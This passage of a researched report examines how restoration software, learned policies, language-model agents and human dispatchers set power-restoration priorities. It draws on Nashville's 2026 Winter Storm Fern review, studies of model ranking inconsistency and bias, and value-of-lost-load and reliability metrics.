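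Utilities report large benefits. Entergy counted 188,792 avoided interruptions and 24.3 million avoided outage minutes in 2025, up from 167,569 interruptions and 13.4 million minutes in 2024. Avoided interruptions rose by 13% but avoided minutes rose by 81%, because the average avoided interruption went from 80 minutes to 129. The minutes are less certain than the number of switching operations, because they depend on an estimate of how long each outage would have lasted. During a winter storm in January 2026, Entergy's system made 19 transfers and avoided about 12,000 interruptions. EC&M's *Duke Energy Florida Implements Self-Healing Power Grid Technology* reports more than 950,000 extended outages avoided since January 2024. These are the companies' own figures, but they are more specific than the claim in EEPower's *It's More Than Tech* that self-healing grids cut the average length of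 interruption per customer by "up to 60%".

Load-shedding relays act even faster. They cut off blocks of customers that engineers chose beforehand, and they don't learn or weigh one customer against another during the emergency.

### Written objectives and vendor defaults

Most priorities in restoration software come from an objective that an engineer wrote down, and small details of the objective can matter a lot. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* uses a fixed formula to shortlist actions before a language model chooses among plans. For reconnecting a load, the score is 0.40 times its demand times its priority weight, plus 0.35 if the load is critical. (Another term, with a coefficient of 0.25, favours actions that bring more load within reach of a power source.)

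The ranking can depend on whether demand is measured in megawatts or kilowatts, because the bonus for critical loads stays the same in either unit. Take a critical clinic that uses 0.1 megawatts and has a weight of 3, and a shopping centre that uses 0.4 megawatts and has a weight of 2. In megawatts, the clinic scores 0.47 and the shopping centre 0.32. In kilowatts, the clinic scores 120.35 and the shopping centre 320, so the shopping centre comes first. The paper justifies its coefficients as emphasising immediate restoration and critical loads, which explains why the score includes both terms but not why the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.35.

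A utility that buys software and keeps the default settings adopts the vendor's priorities. SEL, which makes grid protection equipment, describes the aim of automatic restoration as reconnecting as many users as possible before their interruption becomes "sustained", meaning longer than five minutes. That is a reasonable default, but it gives every user equal weight and places special importance on reconnecting them within five minutes.

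In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a vendor's default in software that advises people whether to go to an emergency department. Good advice depends on how likely an emergency is, which is a factual question, and on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit, which is a value choice. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the software should send in anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1/(1 + *R*). The threshold is one in two when *R* = 1 and one in six when *R* = 5.

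In an earlier test, the consumer product ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and sent in about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily. But GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran it, was good at ranking cases by urgency. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. They couldn't reproduce the product exactly, and the default trade-off doesn't explain all of its mistakes. Still, many of the mistakes that looked like poor medical knowledge seem to have come from a priority that nobody had stated. A restoration tool could likewise predict outages well but give too little weight to the people they harm most.

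### Rewards in learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action or at the end of a run, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Whoever decides how the reward is calculated sets the policy's priorities, but the policy doesn't contain a list of them that a dispatcher could read.

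*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (Amani, Ardali and Kargarian, 2026) describes a policy trained to assign repair crews. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar, 2025) describes several policies trained to operate switches together. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) covers sharing power from local generators, and *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews* (2025) covers moving generators and crews. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to choose which region of Tallahassee, Florida, a repair team should visit next.

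| Work | What the policy maximises | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | −α(energy not supplied) − β(travel) − γ(idle time) − η(violations) + κ(critical loads restored) | The terms match "restoration goals"; no values or reasons for the coefficients |
| Dolatyabi and colleagues | α(increase in weighted power) − β(line losses as a share of generation) − λ(violations) | Weights from 1 to 10 show importance; no reason for who gets which |
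| *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* | Weighted power, less μ times the weighted power withdrawn since the last step, with a voltage term scaled by λ | The penalty on withdrawals keeps restoration steady when generation varies |
| *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews* | Weighted load restored, as a share of all weighted load | The scaling makes training more stable |
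| Jiang and colleagues | Minus the average outage length across regions, with a limit on differences between income groups | Records in which poorer regions waited longer |

Most of these reasons are about engineering or training, and only Jiang and colleagues argue from evidence about who waits. In the reward used by Amani and colleagues, the ratio of κ to α determines how much unsupplied energy the policy trades for restoring a critical load sooner. Readers can't work out that trade-off without the values of κ and α. The penalty on withdrawals in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* has a technical purpose, but it also favours whoever got power first. With a large μ, a policy would avoid rotating outages, even though some people would consider them the fairest way to share a shortage.

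The usual performance figures don't show whether a policy served the right people. Dolatyabi and colleagues report restoring load equal to more than 95% of the available generation on a large test network. But the network has 25 megawatts of demand and only 2.4 megawatts of generation, so more than 90% of the demand stays unserved. Almost any policy that used up the generation would do well on this measure, regardless of which loads it supplied. Each simulation also placed the critical loads at random, so the weights don't represent a real community's priorities.

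Learned policies have a practical advantage. Across 300 simulated storms, the policy from Amani and colleagues had a median of 28 megawatt-hours not supplied, compared with 30 for a conventional optimiser that re-solved the problem as reports came in. The policy revised a plan in about 8 milliseconds, while the optimiser took about 30 seconds. A simple rule based on the value of each repair per unit of time left 44 megawatt-hours unsupplied. *Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to minimise the total expected duration of disruption when a crew doesn't know which parts of the network are broken.

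### Copying past dispatch records

In imitation learning, software learns to reproduce decisions that people or other systems have already made. Nobody has to write an objective, because the software is scored on how closely it matches those decisions. It also learns whatever priorities produced the examples, including ones that nobody would defend.

Amani and colleagues tested this approach as a comparison, training a model to imitate an optimiser's plans. The model left 33 megawatt-hours unsupplied and performed less well in conditions unlike its training data. Because it copied an optimiser, its objective was one that somebody had written, which made this less risky than copying human dispatchers would be.

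Jiang and colleagues obtained Tallahassee's repair requests and electricity use for 2018, including during Hurricane Michael. Officials told them that the city often set the restoration order by the number of requests from each region, because it couldn't tell who had power. Regions with ten or fewer requests had outages 34% longer than the others, and lower-income regions tended to wait longer (the correlation between income and outage length was −0.61). These figures don't show how much of the difference the ordering caused. But software trained to match the city's decisions would probably learn to put regions with few requests later. Deleting income from the data wouldn't fix this, because the number of requests would still be there.

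Old records can also affect a policy that doesn't imitate people. Jiang and colleagues found that repair times varied much more in some regions than in others, and they warn that predictions tend to be more accurate for groups with more data. Reinforcement learning tends to favour actions with more certain results. A region that sent in few requests could therefore get an uncertain repair estimate and, as a result, a later visit, though Jiang and colleagues' own system adjusts for this.

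### What a language model adds

Training on text and people's feedback affects which needs a language model treats as urgent before a utility gives it any instructions. The utility's instructions then describe the task and may state some priorities. The model relies on tendencies from its training for anything the instructions don't cover.

Published agents for grid operation mostly run on test networks. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, lets people request grid studies in ordinary language and passes the calculations to conventional solvers. *Grid-Agent* (2025) goes further and fixes problems such as voltage violations by itself in simulation, though the paper presents this as exploratory work, not a finished product. The system tries to use as few control actions as possible, which could favour one large cut in demand over several small ones.

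*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* describes a system that comes closer to choosing a restoration order. Several agents running GPT-5.4 propose plans, a simulator checks that each is physically possible, and another agent picks one. That agent is instructed to prefer feasible plans, "more critical restoration, and stronger weighted restoration". The instructions don't cover cases where one plan restores an extra critical load and another restores much more weighted load. The agents restored more weighted load than a conventional search method on all three test networks, but the priority weights varied at random between scenarios. The result is evidence that the agents can pursue the weights they receive, but it provides little evidence about what they would do without any.

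*LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures* (Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test of how a language model ranks repairs. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 200 invented residents and choose between pairs of repairs, drawn from nine power or water repairs in three communities. None of the repairs depended on another being done first. The researchers combined 7,200 answers into one ranking. Water for a school in the most vulnerable community came first, and water for a commercial area came last.

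The researchers then changed the prompt's wording, tone or layout in five ways without changing the facts, and each change reversed the order of roughly 8 to 11 of the 36 pairs. Restoring power to homes in the most vulnerable community ranked anywhere from first to eighth, depending on the version, while the commercial repair stayed near the bottom. Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya and colleagues conclude that vulnerability strongly influenced the ranking, but removing the explanation of the vulnerability score changed the order less than any of those five changes did. GPT-3.5 is very old by 2026 standards, and some of the differences in ranking may be random variation between runs.

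Newer models can still vary in this way. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare pairs of people who needed housing help or emergency care. The study tested for circular preferences, where a model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. It separately tested how much the final ranking changed between runs. Llama had the fewest circular preferences, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings. A utility that ran only one of these tests could choose a model that did badly on the other. When preferences are circular, a person's place in the queue depends partly on how the ranking software happens to break the circle.

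Stating the priority as a number helps, but how much depends on the model. Yamin and colleagues gave models different ratios between the harm of a missed emergency and that of an unnecessary visit, then inferred from the models' decisions which ratios they had applied. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially for extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models hardly adjusted when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. When no ratio was stated, the defaults differed between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. A utility could therefore alter its priorities by updating a model or by reducing its reasoning to save money.

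A model's priorities can also come from the question it is asked. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that the fairness criterion a model applied depended on what it was asked to decide. A model might therefore apply different principles to "Which repair should come first?" and "Is this schedule fair?", even with the same facts.

Models may also respond to characteristics that should make no difference. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that many prominent models favoured some demographic groups in emergency-department triage. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites earlier tests in which severity ratings and allocations changed with a patient's nationality, religion or body type in otherwise identical cases. Such a bias can be consistent, and the checks that Pokharel and colleagues propose would then miss it. The repair test with GPT-3.5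 would also miss it, because the test described each community only by its damage, its vulnerability score and whether it was urban, suburban or rural.

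## What did one city's restoration queue do in 2026?

Winter Storm Fern, an ice storm on 24 and 25 January 2026, cut off power to about half of Nashville's electricity customers. Staff at Nashville Electric Service (NES) ranked the repairs by hand in a spreadsheet. PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review* (2026) describes in detail how NES decided what to repair first.

The consultants interviewed 60 people, from executives to line workers, and made 176 requests for data. They worked for two law firms on a review the utility's own board had approved. They mostly judged the utility against standard industry practice, so the review is good evidence of what staff did but weaker evidence that the practice itself is right.

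Half of the affected customers had power again after about 64 hours, and 90% had it by the ninth day of the 12-day restoration. Crews were scarce for most of that time. The restoration workforce grew from about 637 people on 25 January to a peak of 3,318 on 4 February, by which time most customers already had power. PA Consulting estimates that getting outside crews sooner would have shortened the restoration by two to five days. It would also have made the order of repairs matter less.

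### The 4 a.m. spreadsheet

Control-room staff compiled the spreadsheet from the latest outage data and sorted it mainly by the number of customers affected. A separate column showed whether an outage included a priority site. Hospitals, water plants and wastewater plants were in the first priority class. The second covered critical communications equipment and nursing homes with life support or advanced care, and the third covered other nursing homes.

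At about 4 a.m. each day, the control room sent the list to three service centres, which planned the day's work before crews reported at 6 a.m. The next day, staff ranked whatever was left and sent a new list.

The utility's written procedures put substations and lines first, with priority customers after even the minor distribution lines. In practice, PA Consulting found, staff sorted by customer numbers while "accounting for" the priority sites. The column was therefore neither a strict tier nor a weight, and an outage with 300 customers and a hospital could have come before or after one with 900 customers, depending on who compiled the list. That person might have had good reasons, such as knowing that the hospital's generator had plenty of fuel, but nobody could tell from the sheet alone whether staff had treated two similar cases alike.

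The service centres could also change the order. They bundled small jobs with large ones nearby to save travel and setup time, and crews sometimes made a quick repair nearby if it didn't delay more important work. This can be efficient even when the goal is to reconnect as many customers as possible. A 20-minute repair for four homes reconnects 12 customers per hour of work if the crew is already there, but only four if the crew has to drive 40 minutes first. As a result, a house near a big fault tends to get power sooner than an identical house far from one.

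Some of the restoration order was outside anyone's control. Ice and fallen trees blocked roads, so crews often worked where they could get through. Repaired lines came down again, and some priority sites lost power more than once. For the first few days, crews shared a single radio channel, and some recalled waiting up to 20 minutes to tell the control room that a repaired line was ready to be switched on.

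During the main restoration work, the utility had crews who weren't qualified to work on higher-voltage lines repair low-voltage wires and the connections to individual homes, using paper lists. Many utilities leave most of these jobs until the end. PA Consulting praised the parallel approach for shortening the restoration.

### A medical register with no place in the queue

None of the three priority classes included private homes. NES's *Critical Referral Program* describes a separate register for residents who continually need an electrically powered, life-sustaining device. Residents had to apply for it themselves and have a physician confirm their need, both at the start and every two years after that. PA Consulting points out that the register missed anyone who didn't apply or couldn't get the confirmation.

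Registration gave people priority only during individual outages. In a widespread outage, as in a storm like Fern, the utility's rule was to finish system repairs first, so registration was not meant to bring anyone's power back sooner. According to the NES form for physicians, the utility sends the list of registered people to emergency management agencies during long outages so that the agencies can help them.

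Mayor Freddie O'Connell appointed a nine-member commission to investigate the storm response, and Metro Nashville's *Winter Storm Commission* sets out its mandate. The commission's interim report of August 2026 credited Nashville's emergency management office with performing well under great pressure but, as WPLN reported, also criticized it for relying too much on personal relationships and having weak formal procedures. The commission also wanted the city to get better at reaching vulnerable residents and people who don't speak English. Its final report is due by 23 February 2027, according to Nashville Scene.

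Registered residents lost power for between a few minutes and many days, and some had none from 25 January to 4 February. NewsChannel 5's *NES Life Support program left vulnerable families with impossible choices* describes a registered family whose eight-year-old daughter needs oxygen every night. They lost power for seven days and paid for a hotel to run her equipment safely. They owned a generator, but it wasn't the safest option for all of her devices. Their insurer advised taking her to an emergency department in a long outage, and her mother said intensive care would be the only option there.

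Nashville hospitals confirmed that people came in during the storm because they needed power for equipment such as oxygen machines. Part of the cost of the repair order therefore fell on hospitals, where a count of customer-hours would miss it. (The state health department had counted 29 weather-related deaths across Tennessee by 5 February, according to TEMA's *Flash Report #14* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether a different repair order would have prevented any of them.)

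Institutions had an easier time getting the utility's attention. Its account managers stayed in direct contact with more than 67 priority customers, including nursing homes and water treatment plants. The girl's family told reporters they received no updates. PA Consulting found that the utility learned of some urgent cases through elected officials and outside agencies rather than through its own procedures.

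Ordinary customers had trouble reporting that they had no power. The text-message service failed three times in four days, for a total of 8 hours and 40 minutes, and staff turned off reporting through the online outage map. On the first day, the call centre had 19 people to answer 5,636 calls, and 65% of callers gave up. Some customers could still report outages, because the utility's online account portal and main phone line kept working. Those who could reach a council member had another option when they couldn't get through by phone.

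After the storm, the utility announced that it would expand the register. Rutherford Source's *NES Announces Enhancements To Referral Program for Those With Medical Needs* (2026) reports that system-wide repairs will still come first in some severe storms. More people may join the register, but they'll have no better claim to an early repair in the next storm of this kind.

### What the utility told the public

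In early February, the utility described two different sequences for restoring power. *Winter Storm Fern* (NES, 2026), on the utility's website, put the largest outages first and single homes last. An NES (2026) fact sheet posted by the city of Brentwood put critical services first and the largest outages second. Neither sequence quite matches the procedures or the daily list.

| Description of the order | What comes first | Where priority sites come |
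|---|---|---|
| Written emergency procedures | Major substations, then transmission and distribution lines | After minor distribution lines |
| Daily spreadsheet | Outages with the most customers | In a separate column, with no fixed rank |
| Website | Largest outage areas | Not mentioned |
| Fact sheet | Hospitals and emergency services | First |

These descriptions can match early in a restoration, when a hospital is likely to be on a main line that thousands of other customers also need, but later they differ. One question on the fact sheet was whether medical facilities could have priority now that each remaining outage affected fewer than 1,000 customers. The utility replied that critical facilities such as hospitals and police came first, but police stations weren't in any of the three priority classes on the spreadsheet.

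Both statements also said that the utility did not prioritise one neighbourhood over another. That's true in that staff didn't sort the list by neighbourhood. But sorting by outage size puts 300 customers on one broken line ahead of 300 spread across ten, so the layout of a neighbourhood's wiring affects its place in the queue.

The fact sheet explained that some areas took longer simply because they had more damage. The worst damage was in the southwest, mostly in the West Service Center's territory. But restoration time also depends on how many crews an area gets. Each centre adjusted its own priorities, and no single working queue covered the whole city. A 50-customer outage in a lightly damaged area could therefore get a crew before a 200-customer outage in the west, even if every centre followed its own list.

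### The senator and the board members

For most of the first week, the public had no estimate of when power would return. The utility's plan called for one within 24 hours of a mass outage, according to Axios' *NES failed to follow its own communication plan after ice storm*, but the utility didn't publish estimates by ZIP code until 31 January. Internal emails show that its chief executive, Teresa Broyles-Aplin, was meanwhile asking staff for updates on behalf of a US senator and two of its board members.

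On 27 January, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office phoned to ask when her home would have power. Broyles-Aplin then wrote to the operations manager that the senator's circuit appeared to be on the "top 20 list" already but had no crew assigned. Nashville Scene reported that Broyles-Aplin asked again the next evening and heard that a broken pole and damaged lines were keeping the crew from the senator's street. Fifty minutes later, the operations manager said he had intervened and a crew was back in the neighbourhood.

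NewsChannel 5's *NES emails show CEO directed staff to give board members, senator special treatment* gives a different sequence, in which the manager said on 27 January, before the second inquiry, that a crew was working in the area. The difference matters because only the Scene's version has a crew returning after the chief executive followed up.

NewsChannel 5 also reported that on 28 January, Broyles-Aplin asked about the home of Casey Santos, whose generator was failing. Santos sits on the board that sets Broyles-Aplin's salary. Within ten minutes of Broyles-Aplin's follow-up message, the operations manager replied that a crew had just called in for its next assignment and that he had sent it to "this station". The crew couldn't restore Santos's power that night and planned to return in the morning. Broyles-Aplin also sought information for Rob McCabe, another board member, writing that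 he wanted updates and wasn't asking for favours.

Santos and McCabe both said they had wanted to know when power would return, and Santos said she had also passed on concerns from people across the service area. The utility replied that checking on an address "does not change prioritization or mean that crews are redirected".

The emails are good evidence that prominent people could get their questions to the utility's leadership when most customers couldn't, but they don't show whether anyone got a faster repair. Santos was without power for about six days and McCabe for seven, while half of the affected customers were reconnected in under three. That makes a large favour unlikely, but a repair due on day eight could still have been moved up to day six.

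The utility's denial also depends on what "redirected" means. The crew that went to Santos's station was between jobs, so nobody had to pull it away from other customers. But a repair queue works by choosing the next job for a free crew. Comparing the assignment with that morning's list would show whether the station was next in line. The evidence that the senator's circuit was in the top 20 before the chief executive intervened counts in the utility's favour, but it doesn't show which of those 20 circuits should have had the next crew.

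### Were system needs the right basis?

PA Consulting concluded that restoration priorities during the widespread outages were "appropriately driven by system restoration requirements", in line with established practice. There is a reasonable case for this, since a house can't get power before the line that feeds it, and repairing a large line also helps device-dependent residents who never registered. Giving registered residents priority would favour people who had managed to complete the paperwork. For someone whose battery lasts a few hours, a repair on day five instead of day seven would still come far too late.

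But "system restoration requirements" combines a physical constraint with a preference for reconnecting the most customers. Suppose two side lines can be repaired in either order and each takes four hours. One serves 60 customers and the other serves 55, including a registered resident. A rule that sorts strictly by customer numbers would start with the 60-customer line. Starting with the other line would restore the resident's power four hours sooner and add only 20 customer-hours to the total outage.

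The utility's published rule required system repairs to come before individual outages, but its service crews were already repairing individual connections while line crews worked on the main system. This also weakens the case for leaving registered residents out of the queue. Where the line in the street was live, service crews could have started with registered residents without delaying any main-line repair. Other homes with individual outages would have waited longer, and the utility would have had to decide whether that was fair.

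### What would software fix in place?

PA Consulting advised the utility to stop using spreadsheets and paper wherever its outage management and dispatch systems could do the same work. It also recommended a common queue that everyone could see, with some freedom for service centres to adapt it. According to Nashville Scene, the utility responded by listing all 58 of the review's recommendations alongside the steps it had taken since the storm, and said it would consider each one.

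One practical reason to make the change is that a list compiled before 4 a.m. can't show that a hospital lost power at 9 a.m. A digital system could also record who assigned each crew, when and why, which would make allegations of favouritism much easier to check.

The spreadsheet let staff list a hospital's priority class beside a customer count without deciding how to combine them, but software that ranks outages automatically needs a rule for doing so. The written procedures put priority sites after minor lines and the fact sheet puts them first, so a programmer would have to choose which to follow. The programmer would also need to know whether registered residents should affect the ranking at all. PA Consulting recommended making information about these residents more visible in the outage software, but that would not necessarily change the order of restoration.

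The system would also need rules on how much freedom crews and service centres have. It could forbid detours to smaller jobs, allow those under a set length, or allow any detour if the crew records a reason. A common queue would raise the question of whether to move crews between service areas when the largest remaining outages are all in one area.

If software constantly re-sorts outages by size, people with small outages could wait longer because new, larger ones keep moving ahead of them. New outages kept appearing after Fern, as trees brought down lines for days. The separate service crews gave individual homes some protection from such delays. A single queue for all the work could remove that protection unless the software reserves those crews for smaller jobs or raises an outage's priority as it gets older.

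Another setting determines when the software treats a home as restored. During the storm, some customers received texts saying their power was back when it wasn't. Broyles-Aplin told the city's commission that the system had counted some homes as restored when crews repaired other parts of their circuit, NewsChannel 5 reported. Smart meter data couldn't always correct the mistake, because parts of the network that collects it had failed. In an automatic queue, the same mistake could take a house without power off the repair list. Whether a home should count as "on" or "off" when its meter isn't reporting depends partly on whether it is worse to send a crew to a house that already has power or to leave out one that doesn't.

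PA Consulting also recommended a formal process for handling high-risk cases reported by elected officials, community groups and other agencies. This process could help people who are missing from the register if the software requires a medical or safety reason for each change and records who approved it. But if the software moves up any address an official asks about, it would make routine the privileged access that critics saw in the emails.

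The utility's outage software included a tool for estimating restoration times, but nobody had configured it for local conditions, so staff didn't use it during Fern. Leaving the priority settings unconfigured could be worse, because the software might still rank repairs using the vendor's defaults.

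## What do the figures for loss and vulnerability measure?

To rank repairs with software, a utility needs figures to rank them by. The easiest to get is the number of customers each repair would reconnect, because the utility already bills every customer. But a customer is an account, not a person, so a block of flats may count as 60 customers or as one, depending on whether the tenants or the landlord hold the accounts.

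### Minutes per customer

Regulators often judge utilities by averages built from these counts. SAIDI, the system average interruption duration index, is the time the average customer spends without power in a year. CAIDI, the customer average interruption duration index, is the average length of an interruption for those who have one. If a utility serves *N* customers, and interruption *i* leaves *n*ᵢ of them without power for *t*ᵢ minutes, then

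SAIDI = Σ*n*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / *N*

CAIDI = Σ*n*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ

If a utility's 1,000 customers all lose power for an hour, SAIDI is 60 minutes. It is also 60 minutes if only 50 of them lose power, for 20 hours each. CAIDI distinguishes the two cases, at 60 minutes and 1,200, but CAIDI can rise even when service improves. On the self-healing feeder, software reconnects 900 of 1,200 customers within a minute. Suppose those 900 would otherwise have waited half an hour, and the other 300 wait two hours either way. US utilities generally exclude interruptions of five minutes or less from both indices, so the software lowers SAIDI on this feeder from 52.5 minutes to 30 but raises CAIDI from 52.5 to 120.

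Neither index accounts for who the customers are. ESIG's *Energy Equity in Power System Operations and Planning*, a discussion paper from an association of grid engineers, warns that the same customers can have the longest outages every time without this showing in the system-wide figures, because utilities don't usually calculate the indices by neighbourhood.

Many US utilities also report SAIDI without major storms. Under the usual engineering standard, IEEE 1366, a utility takes the logarithm of each day's SAIDI over five years and sets a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. It reports any day above the threshold separately. This is reasonable because one storm can account for much of the total. Texas customers went without power for roughly 1,500 minutes on average in 2021, the year of Winter Storm Uri, according to figures that Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024) quote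 in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*. The average for 2013 to 2022 was about 390 minutes a year, so 2021 alone made up nearly 40% of the decade's total. A regulator who looked only at the full figure would learn more about the weather than about how well utilities maintained their lines.

However, the exclusion weakens the incentive to prepare for storms. If a regulator sets rewards and penalties by the figure without storms, a utility earns no reward for shortening outages during an ice storm. Tree trimming is still rewarded because it also helps on ordinary days. But contracts for outside crews, a call centre that can handle thousands of callers and an up-to-date list of patients at home mostly help in storms, when the restoration order matters most.

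Slower repairs can improve a utility's annual figure when a storm day is near the threshold. If the threshold is six minutes, a storm day with a SAIDI of 5.9 minutes counts in full, but if slower repairs push it to 6.1, the whole day is excluded. This doesn't mean that utilities slow down on purpose, but a regulator who relies on the figure should also review storms separately.

### Putting a price on an outage

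The value of lost load is meant to measure how much an outage costs the people who have it, which customer counts leave out. Nobody sells reliability separately from electricity, so economists have to estimate its price. They can ask people what they would pay to avoid an outage (willingness to pay) or what compensation they would want for one (willingness to accept). They can also ask businesses to add up their losses.

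Australia's energy regulator, the AER, uses surveys of both kinds. For *Values of customer reliability 2024* (2024), it surveyed nearly 6,000 households and businesses about unexpected outages of different lengths at different times. For each type of outage, the calculation combines the dollar value customers place on avoiding it, the electricity they would have used, and how often such outages happen. If a household would pay $40 to avoid an outage during which it would have used one kilowatt-hour, the value is $40 per kilowatt-hour. Very large businesses instead reported what an outage would cost them.

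The table gives national values from the AER's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) in Australian dollars per kilowatt-hour. The last column raises these values by 3.81% for inflation, as set out in the AER's *Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment* (2025), which took effect on 18 December 2025.

| Customer class | 2019 survey, in 2024 dollars | 2024 survey | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
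| Households | 29.0 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Agriculture | 45.7 | 22.3 | 23.1 |
| Commercial | 53.7 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
| Industrial | 76.9 | 33.5 | 34.8 |
| Very large: services | 12.7 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Very large: industrial | 142.2 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| Very large: mines | 42.4 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| Very large: metals | 23.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Under the 2019 figures, an operator who shed the least valuable load first would have cut off households before ordinary factories. Under the 2024 figures, the order would have been reversed. The harm from outages probably didn't change that much in five years. AER found that households were willing to pay more and used less electricity, but it had also switched to a new source of data on household use. It says a different mix of respondents may have shifted the results for businesses. The values for very large businesses come from only 37 usable responses across four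 classes.

The AER publishes these values for decisions such as whether a new line is worth its cost, not for deciding the order of repairs. The values are averages, and even if they are accurate enough to justify a substation, they could be too rough to decide which of two streets to repair first.

A damage function is more detailed than a flat price because it gives the loss from an outage as a function of its length, the season, the time of day and whether customers had notice. It can assign a bakery a large initial loss for a batch ruined in the first minute and a smaller loss for each later hour. The main American example is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, which utility planners routinely use to value investments in reliability, according to Berkeley Lab's *Release of Updated ICE Calculator* (2025). Version 2.2, from February 2026, draws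 on 15 surveys covering 30 utility service territories. The calculator is for local outages of up to 24 hours, according to T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025).

ESIG objects that planning around such estimates favours the restoration order that does the least economic damage, which may not be the order that best protects vulnerable people. A shop's lost sales are easier to record in a survey than a retired person's fear that an oxygen machine will fail, which no business reports as a loss.

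### Income and electricity use

What people say they would pay depends on what they can afford. Suppose two people rely on identical oxygen machines, and one could pay at most $500 to avoid a long outage while the other could pay only $50. A survey of willingness to pay would record ten times as much harm for the first person. Ofgem, the British regulator, lists income among the likely reasons why estimates differ between studies, along with how reliable people's supply already is and how entitled they feel to continuous power.

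When a survey asks how much compensation people would accept for an outage, their budgets don't limit their answers, but people who need cash may settle for less. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found that customers would accept less for a short interruption than in a 2011 study. Possible reasons it gives include battery-powered devices, better internet connections, a more reliable supply and pressure from the cost of living. The first three would mean that short outages do less harm or worry people less, while the last would mean only that people have less money.

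Despite this fall, NERA's main figure of £23,271 per megawatt-hour was almost the same as the 2011 study's £23,575 in 2025 prices. Customers were also using less electricity, so the smaller amount of money was divided by a smaller amount of energy. People cared more about avoiding power cuts in winter, but they also used more electricity then, so the value per megawatt-hour was lower in winter than in summer. An operator who compared outages by that figure alone would wrongly treat summer outages as worse than winter ones.

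Households can be ranked wrongly for a similar reason. Suppose two households would each pay $20 to avoid the same outage, during which one would have used one kilowatt-hour and the other four. Together they would pay $40 for five kilowatt-hours, an average of $8 per kilowatt-hour. If the utility multiplies this average by each household's use, it counts a loss of $8 for the first and $32 for the second. A household that uses less because it keeps its heating low to save money would then count for a quarter as much as its neighbour, although both would pay the same amount to avoid the outage. A value per household-hour would avoid this problem, but income would still affect how much households would pay.

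Some regulators use a single value for everyone, so wealthier districts don't outrank poorer ones just because their residents offered to pay more in a survey. But a single value also does not account for differences in need. Electricity North West's *Value of Lost Load (VoLL) to Customers* (2019) found that values varied considerably among households, with significant differences for rural customers and people in vulnerable circumstances. The company's *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report* (2020) points out that a uniform value assumes an outage affects all customers equally.

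### Outages that last for days

The AER's values apply to outages of up to 12 hours, and the AER has separate values for longer ones. Britain's standard value comes from questions about outages of up to four hours, so scaling it to a five-day outage misses any harm that starts after the first four hours.

Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), written for a network company in north-west England, tries to fill this gap. It starts from the standard value, which comes to £167 a day for an average household, and adds costs that the short-outage surveys miss. For a highly vulnerable household with an electric car, five days without power cost £2,304:

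| Cost | Amount | Total over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value of lost load | £167 a day | £835 |
| Heating, lighting and connectivity | £111 a day | £555 |
| Being unable to cook | £75 a day, times 1.5 for vulnerable customers | £562.50 |
| Risk to health from cold | £5 a day, highly vulnerable customers only | £25 |
| Being unable to charge the car | £35 a day after the first day | £140 |
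| Disruption to work | £25 per working day, four days | £100 |
| Spoiled food | Once | £86 |

The total is nearly three times the standard value, so the method corrects for length, but it adjusts much less for vulnerability. The household's health risk counts for less than a twentieth of the harm from being unable to cook. If the same household weren't vulnerable, the total would be £2,091, only about 9% lower. A repair order based on these figures would give ten highly vulnerable households about the same weight as eleven that aren't vulnerable.

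The £5 is so low because Economic Insight based it on what cold homes cost the National Health Service. The consultants divided the annual cost by the number of vulnerable households in very cold homes, then spread the result over the days from October to March. The estimate covers treatment for illnesses that cold makes worse. It doesn't cover harm from a ventilator stopping, and it includes a death only through what the health service spent beforehand. Economic Insight calls the estimate conservative and intends its figures for investment decisions, where the right order of magnitude may be enough. If the same figures were used to decide the order of repairs, they would give a crew almost no reason to reach a patient first.

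### Why state a price at all?

Despite these distortions, an operator who refuses to state a price still acts on an implied one, such as the $1,460 per resident-hour in the four-fault example. Leaving that figure out of the plan makes it harder to question.

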